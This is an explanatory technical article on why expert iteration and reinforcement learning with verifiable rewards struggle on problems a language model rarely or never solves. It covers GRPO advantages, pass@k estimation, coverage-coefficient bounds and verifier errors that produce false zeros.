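# Coverage limits of expert iteration and reinforcement learning in language models

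## How a model learns from its own correct answers

Expert iteration and reinforcement learning train a language model on text it has written itself. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check sorts right answers from wrong ones, and training makes the right ones more likely. Developers use these methods mostly in mathematics, programming and formal proof, where checking an answer takes far less work than producing one.

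Both methods need some correct answers to start from. If the model never solves a problem, the check rejects every answer, and there is no correct answer to make more likely. Researchers discuss this limit in terms of *coverage*, which is how much probability a model gives to good responses. Coverage also underlies a dispute that began in 2025 over whether such training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

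### The filter-and-finetune loop

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated here as a probability distribution over responses to a problem. The *base model* is the same model before this training. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy, and a *verifier* is a program that marks rollouts correct or incorrect.

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for this school problem: "Pencils come in boxes of 12. Maya buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left?" The answer is 69. Two rollouts multiply 7 by 12, subtract 15 and get 69. Of the other six, one stops at 84, one adds the 15 and gets 99, one adds 7 to 12 before subtracting and gets 4, and three make arithmetic mistakes and get 79, 63 and 57. The verifier compares each final number with 69. It doesn't check the working, so a rollout that reached 69 through two mistakes that cancelled out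 would also pass.

The filter-and-finetune loop throws away the six failures and fine-tunes the policy on the two successes. This fine-tuning adjusts the model's numerical weights so that each token (a word or piece of a word) in those two solutions becomes more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. The updated policy then writes new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) sampled 32 solutions for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, fine-tuned the model on the correct ones, and repeated the process. Each round of fine-tuning restarted from the base model to limit drift, and gains shrank after a couple of rounds. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) applies the loop at a much larger scale, to 1.78 million mathematical statements written in the formal language Lean. The model writes 16 proofs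 per statement, and one correct proof per statement, chosen at random, goes into the training set. The Lean compiler checks every step, so it rejects proofs whose mistakes cancel out.

For a single problem, the success probability *s* is the chance that one rollout is correct. Singh and colleagues' derivation implies that a policy that imitated the filtered rollouts perfectly would give each correct response its old probability divided by *s*, and each incorrect response zero. If *s* is 1/4 on the pencil problem, every correct solution becomes four times as likely. The relative probabilities of correct solutions stay the same, and a solution that had zero probability before still has zero. If *s* = 0, the division is undefined, and the training set has no entry for the problem.

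In real fine-tuning, all problems share the same weights, so training on one can change the model's responses to another. The model may begin to solve a problem it has never solved after training on related ones, but that gain comes from the other problems.

### Expert iteration and what the search contributed

The loop is a reduced form of *expert iteration*, which means repeatedly training a policy to imitate an improved version of itself. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it for Hex, a board game in which each of two players tries to connect two opposite sides with stones. The policy, called the "apprentice", was a neural network that proposed a move directly from the board position. The "expert" was Monte Carlo tree search, which plays through many possible continuations, records the results, and searches more on the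 moves that do well. On a 9×9 board, the expert ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network was trained to predict the expert's choices, and the improved network then guided the next search, which produced better moves to imitate.

In this scheme, the search adds moves that the network would hardly ever have played. It tries every legal move in the current position at least once, however little probability the network gives it, and runs more simulations of any unlikely move that turns out well. Anthony and colleagues stress that search can find strong moves far from the apprentice's policy.

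Most language-model versions of expert iteration have dropped the tree search used in the original method. Singh and colleagues note this difference in their own method, which only samples from the model. The "expert" is then the same policy with a verifier that removes wrong answers. This filtering makes the expert outperform the policy alone, but it adds no new solutions, because the policy wrote every remaining answer without help.

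Search is often left out because it is hard to use with language models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it tried Monte Carlo tree search and gave it up, partly because the space of possible texts is exponentially larger than that of chess positions and partly because it could not easily train a model to judge unfinished solutions. A Hex player on a 9×9 board has at most 81 moves to choose from, while a language model chooses from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens for each token of its response.

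Some groups still use search. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, trained a prover for Lean with a search that expanded up to 512 partial proofs per attempt, tried eight candidate next steps at each, and used a learned estimate of the remaining proof length to choose which to expand next. Eight rounds of expert iteration raised the share of held-out library statements proved in one attempt from 56.3% to 62.6%. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search within reinforcement learning, treating each 256-token chunk as a move and searching to a depth of about 64. Unlike plain sampling, such searches can combine good steps that rarely appear together in a single rollout. But the policy still generates the candidate steps, so there is no guarantee that every move gets tried, as there is in Hex.

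### Why self-play games rarely meet the problem

Besides search, game-playing programs have a second protection in *self-play*, where the program plays against copies of itself. One side normally wins, and in Hex a draw is impossible, so even a game between two beginners usually produces a winner whose moves can be reinforced. As the player improves, so does its opponent. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which describes training simulated bodies to block, tackle and dodge each other, calls this a natural curriculum, because at any level an equally skilled opponent provides the right difficulty.

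Self-play does not fully protect against losing the training signal. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports that when AlphaZero plays itself, the share of drawn games rises with thinking time, in ordinary chess and in all the rule variants tested. The signal in chess therefore weakens when players are too strong to beat each other, whereas a language model loses it on problems too hard to solve. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that self-play can also cycle, with agents forgetting how to beat their earlier versions.

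In self-play, a model only has to beat a copy of itself, so its opponent is always at its own level. A mathematics problem does not adjust to the solver in this way, and the answer to the pencil problem is 69 however weak the model is. Polu and colleagues made the same point about theorem proving, where a prover faces a fixed set of statements, and a statement that is too hard does not produce easier ones to practise on first.

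### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, named the current approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots scored each response with a second model that predicted human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a verifier, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* then applied RLVR to a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions. The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

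DeepSeek's algorithm was *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the policy writes a group of rollouts, 16 in the case of *DeepSeek-R1*, and the verifier gives rollout *i* a reward rᵢ, here 1 or 0. GRPO then converts the rewards into *advantages*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / d

where m is the average reward in the group and d its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, more strongly the larger the number. The group average stands in for a separate network that an older algorithm, PPO, needs in order to estimate how much reward to expect.

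On the pencil problem m is 0.25 and d is about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With right-or-wrong rewards the formula simplifies, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows: a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the number wrong divided by the number correct. For groups of eight that gives:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
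|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

A lone success gets the biggest boost in the table, but when all eight rollouts fail, none of them gets a boost. Every reward is 0, so the average is 0 and the numerator rᵢ − m is 0 for each rollout. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as in the formula in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026). As a result, the rewards don't move the policy in any direction. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) subtracts the average without dividing, gets the same zeros, and calls the affected problems the "dead zone".

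In practice the update may not be exactly zero. Many GRPO runs include a penalty that pulls the policy back towards a reference model, whatever the rewards are. *DeepSeek-R1* also rewarded putting the reasoning between the proper tags, so a group of wrong answers would still have had unequal rewards if only some of them used the tags correctly. The model would have learned better formatting from that group, but not how to solve the pencil problem.

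Some training recipes discard these groups. The GRPO variant DAPO, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses it, keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which all rollouts failed and found that it correlated strongly with lower performance (r = −0.86). But a worse model fails more problems almost by definition, so a correlation like this would appear even if the lack of training signal from those problems did no damage.

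### Learning from successes only, or from failures too

The filter-and-finetune loop learns from only two of the eight pencil rollouts, while GRPO learns from all eight. *DeepSeekMath* notes this difference and reports that GRPO outperformed a method that also sampled new answers during training but learned only from the correct ones. However, its GRPO runs also used graded scores from a learned reward model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from every rollout.

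Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared the two more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that initially averaged 23.6% on their three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT, a successes-only method, raised the average to 52.3%, or 56.1% with two technical corrections. GRPO raised it to 56.3%. RAFT improved faster at first, but its responses became less varied and GRPO overtook it. Successes-only training seems to work less well for very small models. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters collapsed within the first 20 steps of such training.

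The loss of variety shows up when a model gets many attempts per problem. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a Qwen model only on its correct rollouts and another copy only on its incorrect ones. The successes-only copy improved at single attempts but fell below the base model when each had more than eight attempts. The failures-only copy matched or beat the base model at every number of attempts tested, up to 256. Lowering a wrong token's probability raises the probabilities of the alternatives, roughly in proportion to their existing values. In the pencil problem, making "84 + 15" less likely makes "84 − 15" more likely if the policy already gave it appreciable probability. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the effect as refining the model's existing knowledge. The result may not be general.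 *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on either kind of rollout alone harmed reasoning, and that the earlier gains from failures-only training held for certain models.

If a model can learn from failures, an all-fail group might still be useful. It contributes nothing in GRPO only because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead gives each rollout a fixed score, +1 if correct and −1 if incorrect, so eight failures all push the policy away from what it wrote. On average, this raises the chance of success, *s*, provided that *s* is above zero. But the average push from all-fail groups is proportional to the gradient of *s*, which equals *s* times the average direction that makes correct responses more likely. The push therefore shrinks as *s* falls and is zero when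 *s* is zero.

Experimental results conflict even for problems the model has some chance of solving. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* presents the fixed standard as an effective solution. Xiong and colleagues trained with the same +1 and −1 rewards and found that problems with only wrong rollouts did significant harm. They credit much of GRPO's lead over that plainer method to the fact that it in effect drops such problems. Their result is unsurprising for the hardest problems, which have vastly more wrong answers than right ones, so training the model away from eight wrong answers mostly moves it toward others.

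The limit appeared early in work on language models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their filter-and-finetune loop stopped solving new training problems because it learned nothing from the ones it failed, so they showed the model the answers to those problems. Sometimes more sampling is enough. If a problem has a 1% success probability, eight rollouts will all fail 92% of the time, but a few hundred would very probably include a success. More sampling doesn't help with a problem that the policy never solves, so that case needs another method.

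## How often the model must succeed before training can start

Suppose that one rollout on a problem is correct with probability *s*. It fails with probability 1 − s, so k independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If each rollout succeeds with probability s = 0.001, a group of eight contains a correct rollout 0.8% of the time. This rises to 23% for a group of 256 and 95% for a group of 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/s rollouts.

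| Success probability s | 8 rollouts | 256 rollouts | 3,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 23% | 95% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

If a model solves a problem with probability s = 0.001 per rollout, a group of 16 rollouts, the size used in *DeepSeek-R1*, would contain a success 1.6% of the time. Over ten passes through the training set, the chance of at least one success on that problem would be about 15%, if training on other problems left s unchanged. GRPO also needs at least one failure in the group, because its advantages are all zero when every rollout gets the same reward. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) therefore gives the chance that a group of N rollouts produces any learning signal as 1 − sᴺ − (1 − s)ᴺ. On hard problems sᴺ is negligible, so this is almost equal to the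 chance of at least one success.

### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows s exactly for a real model and problem, so researchers estimate pass@k from a sample of n rollouts, c of which are correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, shows that using c/n in place of s underestimates pass@k on average. The curve 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ flattens as s rises, so overestimating s raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With s = 0.001 and 256 rollouts, the true pass@256 is 23%, but this method's estimates average about 15%.

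The paper uses this estimator instead:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k rollouts that contain only failures. The probability that all k independent rollouts in a given set fail is (1 − s)ᵏ, so the fraction's expected value is also (1 − s)ᵏ and the estimator is unbiased. In the pencil example, two of eight rollouts were correct. Of the 70 possible sets of four rollouts, 15 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%, compared with 68% from the shortcut.

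The formula applies only when n counts independent attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a misuse in which n is the number of test cases run on a single program. One program that passes nine of ten tests is not equivalent to ten programs of which nine are correct.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and it can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. If a model solves one problem half the time and another never, its average success rate is 25%. Putting 25% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a pass@8 of 90%, but the true figure is just under 50%, because extra attempts don't help with the second problem.

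### Long solutions

The probability of success, s, can be very small when solutions are long. If a solution has 20 steps, the policy gets each one right half the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer, then s is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success would require about three million rollouts.

Small improvements in each step compound in the same way. Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 60% makes s 38 times larger, and at 90% the policy solves the problem 12% of the time. Real models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so multiplying step probabilities can underestimate s.

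Most of these attempts are needed because the verifier checks only the final answer. If it could check every step as the policy wrote it, each step would take two attempts on average, and the whole solution about 40.

### What ideal filtering changes

Perfect imitation of the filtered rollouts, as the previous section explained, divides the probability of each correct response by s and sets the rest to zero. In symbols, the new probability of response y to problem x is

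p(y|x) · r(x,y) / s(x)

where p(y|x) is the old probability and r(x,y) is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. Filtering therefore never adds a response.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, which has a milder version of the same effect. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Invisible Leash?* that the ideal solution under this penalty multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, and that pass@k cannot fall at any k. The drops in pass@k described in later sections must therefore come from some departure from this ideal.

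One departure is the size of the group. Suppose that half of all rollouts on the pencil problem are correct and that 1% of all rollouts use an unusual correct method, such as adding 12 seven times instead of multiplying. Plyusov and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a group produces an update without containing the unusual method:

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (s − τ)ᴺ − (1 − s)ᴺ

where τ is the probability of the unusual method, here 0.01. The chance is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update at all, and very large ones usually include the rare method. The groups in between are affordable, and they mostly reinforce whatever was already common.

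Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct responses rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of them, while the other correct responses became less likely. The simulation treats responses as unrelated items, so its exact thresholds don't carry over to language models.

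### How quickly a rare success grows

Even when s is above zero, the training rule has a large effect on how long s stays small. The simplest case has one correct response and one wrong one. A *softmax* turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so if θ is the correct response's score minus the wrong one's, then

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

and raising θ slightly raises s at the rate s(1 − s).

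Ordinary policy-gradient training maximises the expected reward, which here is s itself. It moves θ in proportion to the slope s(1 − s), and each unit of movement in θ changes s by s(1 − s) again. Multiplying the two gives

ds/dt = s²(1 − s)²

where t is the number of training steps times the learning rate. While s is small, this is roughly s², which means that 1/s falls by about one per unit of time. A policy that starts at s = 0.001 has to bring 1/s down from 1,000, and solving the equation exactly gives 1,013 units of time to reach s = 1/2. From one in a million it takes about a million.

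Now suppose training maximises log s. The slope of log s is the slope of s divided by s, so θ rises at the rate 1 − s. While s is small, this rate is almost 1, and each unit of time multiplies s by about 2.7. The time for s to reach 1/2 therefore grows only like log(1/s₀), where s₀ is the starting value of s.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this second rule has a simple form: average the updates from the successful rollouts alone, dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts. It also works out the corresponding weight for GRPO, which lies between the two. Applying those weights to the two-response case gives these times:

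| What training maximises | Weight on the slope of s | Time from s = 0.001 to 1/2 | Time from one in a million to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1,013 | about 1,000,000 |
| GRPO's implicit objective | 1/√(s(1 − s)) | 63 | 2,000 |
| Log of s | 1/s | 7.9 | 14.8 |

A policy that starts at exactly s = 0 stays there under all three rules. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which solves equations of this kind for RLVR, calls the boundary "absorbing" for that reason.

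The short times in the last row assume that training can follow the exact slope of log s. In practice, the slope has to be estimated by averaging over successful rollouts, and there is nothing to average when none succeed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that with N rollouts per step, the average weight is (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)/s instead of 1/s. For s = 0.001 and N = 8, that is about 8 instead of 1,000. *ANCORA* (2026), which uses the same rule, describes the reduction as multiplication by the probability that the group contains at least one success.

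At a success rate of s = 0.001, the first success takes 1,000 rollouts on average. If training on it multiplies s by 2.7, the second takes about 370 more and the third about 135, and escaping the low success rate takes around 1,600 in total. Dividing by the number of successes lets each success raise s substantially, but it doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed to get the first one.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes a procedure that follows the slope of log s without bias by sampling until B correct responses have appeared, then fine-tuning on them. This takes B/s rollouts on average and never finishes if s is 0. The paper also expresses doubt that anyone has a rigorous reason for preferring the logarithm, especially when a problem has many acceptable responses.

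A higher learning rate would also speed up the first row of the table if there were only one problem, but a training batch mixes problems, and a step large enough to matter at s = 0.001 would be far too large at s = 0.5. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) makes a related point about Adam, the standard optimiser. Adam automatically rescales each update, but it does this for the whole batch together, so problems whose rewards hardly vary still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is √(s(1 − s)), which is only 0.03 at s = 0.001.

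*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports an image-classification experiment that comes close to these conditions. ImageNet's standard task has 1,000 labels, so an untrained classifier is right about once in 1,000 guesses. The model's output gives the exact probability of the right label, so the methods can be compared with training on the exact slope of log s. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, made no meaningful progress even with a very large number of guesses per image. Dividing by the number of successes came close to exact training once there were enough guesses. In a second test, on mazes, the researchers first gave the model some supervised training so that its success rate would not start at zero.

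Training can take longer with more than two possible responses, because the policy can get stuck on the second-best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions of different value. When the policy starts with 5% probability on the best action and 1% on the second best, exact gradient steps bring it close to the optimum within 100 iterations. When those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. The same problem can arise in training that gives partial credit, such as a reward for formatting, but not when responses are only marked right or wrong, because then there is no second-best response.

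The wait can be even longer when decisions are made in sequence. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the score of the best action at one state keeps falling until training has made enough progress at other states. By then the action is much rarer than it was at the start, so the initial value of 1/s can badly underestimate the wait.

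### Why zero probability is the wrong test

A distribution's *support* is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. Under the filtering formula, training cannot take a model outside the support of its base model. This limit rules out almost nothing for a language model. Wu and colleagues point out that a softmax with finite scores gives every token some probability, and therefore every finite response too. A response has zero probability only when the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens or forbids certain tokens.

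Nominal support therefore includes a correct proof of almost anything. But a model that chose each of 200 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write any given 200-token proof with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too low for the proof ever to appear in practice.

Wu and colleagues instead call a problem accessible if s is above some chosen threshold, so which problems are accessible depends on the sampling budget. On a set of dice puzzles, their 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved none with four attempts each, 2% with eight, 36% with 256 and all of them with 8,192. Training can also make a problem accessible without changing the nominal support, by making a very rare solution more likely.

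*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) counts a problem as within the base model's support if the model's success probability, s, shrinks no faster than some fixed power of the response length, N tokens. A problem is outside the support if the model does little better than random guessing, which succeeds with probability V⁻ᴺ for a vocabulary of size V. In the paper's simplified model, the number of verifier verdicts needed for training grows in proportion to 1/s, so it grows at most polynomially with length inside the support and can grow exponentially outside it.

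The analysis so far assumes that only a problem's own successes can change s. In a real network, all problems share the same weights, so training on one can change s for another. Suppose two problems depend on the same skill, with success probabilities of 50% and 0.1%, and training on the first adds the same amount to θ for both. If the first rises to 99%, its odds go from 1:1 to 99:1. The second problem's odds are also multiplied by 99, which raises its success probability to 9% without a single success of its own. The chance that a group of eight attempts at the second problem contains a success then rises from 0.8% to more than 50%.

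Real problems won't share a skill so neatly, and training on one can also lower s on another. But *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a simplified model with several levels of difficulty, that training on easier problems can help with harder ones. As the model masters one level, the next begins to supply a learning signal, which limits how long the reward at that next level can stay below 0.01. So whether a problem stays unsolved depends on the other problems in the training set as well as on its initial s.

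### The coverage coefficient

The arguments so far concern particular training rules, and a different algorithm could conceivably do better. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a limit for every algorithm that gets its responses by sampling from a model. The paper counts the responses the algorithm samples separately from the reward queries it makes.

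The algorithm's goal is high reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The best policy for this goal, π*, multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio between the two policies over all problems and responses:

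C_cov = max π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)

For right-or-wrong rewards it has a close connection to s. Every correct response to a problem has the ratio

exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s · exp(1/β))

This ratio is close to 1/s when s is well above exp(−1/β), and close to exp(1/β) when s is well below it. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 957 for a problem with s = 0.001 and about 21,600 for one with s = 0.000001. The hardest problem in the set determines C_cov.

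Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of sampled responses must be at least on the order of

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The second term looks like a way round the first, but C_cov can never be larger than exp(R_max/β) anyway, because the penalty keeps π* near the base model. In the one-in-a-million example, π* itself would solve the problem only about 2% of the time. The bound is lower than 1/s there because the target is less ambitious.

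The proof hides one high-reward response among many and gives it a low probability under the base model. The algorithm may sample from any policy in a large family, including ones that it has trained. But none of those policies produces the hidden response often unless its parameters already point almost directly at it. The algorithm can search through the parameters, which takes exponentially many samples in the number of features d, or it can sample from the base model about C_cov times. (The full theorem allows one more option, which is to ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses. The short form of the bound also assumes that d is at least 1/β³.)

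The bound describes the worst case, so some problems with poor coverage may be much easier. The proof also covers only a single problem, so it doesn't show whether success on easier problems could raise s on a hard one. A real training run might get around the bound this way.

#### Why a few rewards can be enough

The number of rewards does not have to grow with C_cov. The theory assumes *linear-softmax* policies, which multiply the base probability of each response by the exponential of a weighted sum of the response's d numerical features. This corresponds to freezing a network and training only its last layer. If the best policy belongs to this family, differences in reward are also weighted sums of the features, so the algorithm has only d weights to learn.

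Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses this. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model, but obtains their rewards only when the pair differs in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. With d features, it soon runs out of new directions. It then fits a reward model, uses it to pick promising responses from further base-model samples, and obtains rewards for a limited number of those. The number of rewards depends on d and the desired accuracy, while the number of samples still grows with C_cov. Even after training, drawing one response from the resulting policy can take about C_cov samples from the base model.

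This saves money or time when rewards are expensive or slow to obtain, as with human judgements or some formal checks. It is much less useful in school mathematics, where generating the rollouts takes most of the compute and comparing a number with the correct answer takes almost none.

The assumption about rewards also makes the saving possible. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study a verifier that gives 1 to a single correct response and 0 to everything else, so learning that one response is wrong provides little information about the others. In their worst case, the number of verdicts also grows with 1/s.

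#### Starting from intermediate states

The 20-step example suggested that the number of samples needed depends on whether the model has to get the whole solution right in one attempt. Foster and colleagues show that this number can fall sharply if the algorithm can return to a partial response and sample new continuations from there (a *reset*). The relevant ratio is then the largest one for any single step, given the steps before it. For a response of H steps, this step-level ratio can be as low as 2 even when C_cov is at least 2ᴴ, which is about a million for 20 steps. A step can be a token or something longer, such as a lemma in a proof.

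Their algorithm for this case fits the policy for the last step first, then works backwards. It needs the best policy to have the linear form at every step, which doesn't follow from having linear rewards for whole responses. They call the algorithm a proof of concept, and its other resource requirements are considerably higher than SpannerSampling's.

Besides resets, the algorithm needs a way to tell good partial solutions from bad ones, which the linear features provide here. If a problem has one correct 20-step solution and every other response looks equally wrong, returning to step 10 does not show whether the first ten steps were right. A known solution could also meet this need by supplying a correct starting point, as the section on giving the model part of a solution describes.

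Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that a verifier that checks each step reduces the worst-case dependence on length from Vᴺ to N times V. In their experiment on an artificial task, step-by-step rewards raised the average success probability on problems where it started near zero, while rewards for the final answer left it at zero.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to full-scale training. Foster and colleagues mention evidence that fine-tuning sometimes behaves as if only the last layer changed, and they describe extending their algorithms beyond the linear case as perhaps the most important open question. A network that learns new features during training could generalise in ways that the linear theory does not cover. The lower bound is easier to carry over, because any algorithm can learn little from a correct response that has never been sampled.

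### When the model supplies its own score

Coverage also matters when there is no verifier. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study models trained on the scores they assign to their own responses. They define sharpening as moving the policy towards the responses that the model scores highest. In their theory, the score is the log-probability that the base model gives to the whole response. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of sharpening in the debate about RLVR, where an outside verifier supplies the reward.

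The difference in reward matters because, if the base model's most likely response to the pencil problem were the one that adds 15 and gets 99, ideal sharpening in this sense would make the model answer 99 every time. Sharpening helps only if the model's likely responses tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues found some support for this in one small model, whose correct solutions to MATH problems had noticeably higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. They also tested seven models on six tasks, sampling 50 responses to each question and keeping the most likely one. This often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step and can miss the most likely response overall.

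Huang and colleagues' filtering method samples several responses per problem, keeps the one with the highest score, and fine-tunes on it. It works if the base model gives its best-scoring responses enough probability for sampling to find them. This is the same requirement as before, with a different definition of "best". They prove that, for a fixed number of samples per problem, no method does substantially better in the worst case.

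They also prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the need for coverage. This is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, which applies to computation rather than the number of samples. The exploration method builds on an algorithm called XPO, which needs few samples but has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in each round, and no one has shown how to do that efficiently.

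## Telling a problem the model cannot solve from one it rarely solves

Eight failures on a problem look the same whether the model would solve it one time in twenty or never, but more sampling helps only in the first case. Sometimes the verifier rejected a correct answer, and then the verifier needs fixing before anyone changes the training.

### What a run of failures proves

If a model solved a problem 31% of the time, eight rollouts would still all fail about 5% of the time. Eight failures therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only success probabilities above about 31%. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit on s is

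1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n for large n.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on s | Chance of this result if s is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 92% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 72% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 28% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The limit never reaches zero, and it applies to a single problem picked in advance. Anyone who screens thousands of problems and keeps the ones with no successes will also collect some that the model can solve but failed by chance. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and it failed every attempt on 147 of them. That count alone is little evidence that the model cannot solve those problems, because a model with a 4% chance of success per attempt on every problem would also be expected to fail all 64 attempts on about 147.

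Fresh attempts can separate the two explanations. At s = 4%, a new group of eight would contain a success 28% of the time. Zhu and Han measured 2.2%, averaged over four rounds, so these problems were much harder than that on average, though the model could still solve some of them. If all 147 were equally hard, s would be about 0.3%. But a dozen problems at 4% and 135 at zero would give almost the same average, and we would need to sample each problem further to learn which is closer to the truth.

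### False zeros

The upper limit also holds only if the attempts are independent and the verifier judges them correctly. A fault in the set-up can make every attempt fail for the same reason, in which case 128 failures provide no more evidence about the model than one. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook of training failures, Verma (2026) advises checking the variance within groups, the code that extracts the answer and the reward for formatting first when the reward stays at zero.

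Truncation is the easiest fault to spot, because the affected rollouts all end at the token limit. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed rollouts on a problem where the model could run code. Five hit the limit of 8,192 tokens before finishing a solution, four of them before running any code and one after a single failed call. The other three used all eight of their allowed turns on a wrong algorithm. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, warn that short limits make easy problems look hard. They found that such problems often cause little trouble in training, because the model learns to compress its reasoning.

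A rollout can also finish with the right answer in the wrong form. On the pencil problem, a verifier that looks for "69" may reject "sixty-nine". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. Acceptance rates depend heavily on configuration. Four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 rejected answers to mathematics problems and found that 38.5% were correct. These answers came from 42.1% of the problems involved, and the most common cause was a difference in language between the answer and the key.

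Checker errors tend to cluster. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on rollouts for the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a model always writes its answer in a format the checker rejects, every rollout in the group will fail. Another study found that a verifier without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. So there is more reason to doubt a zero on a hard problem than the checker's average error rate suggests.

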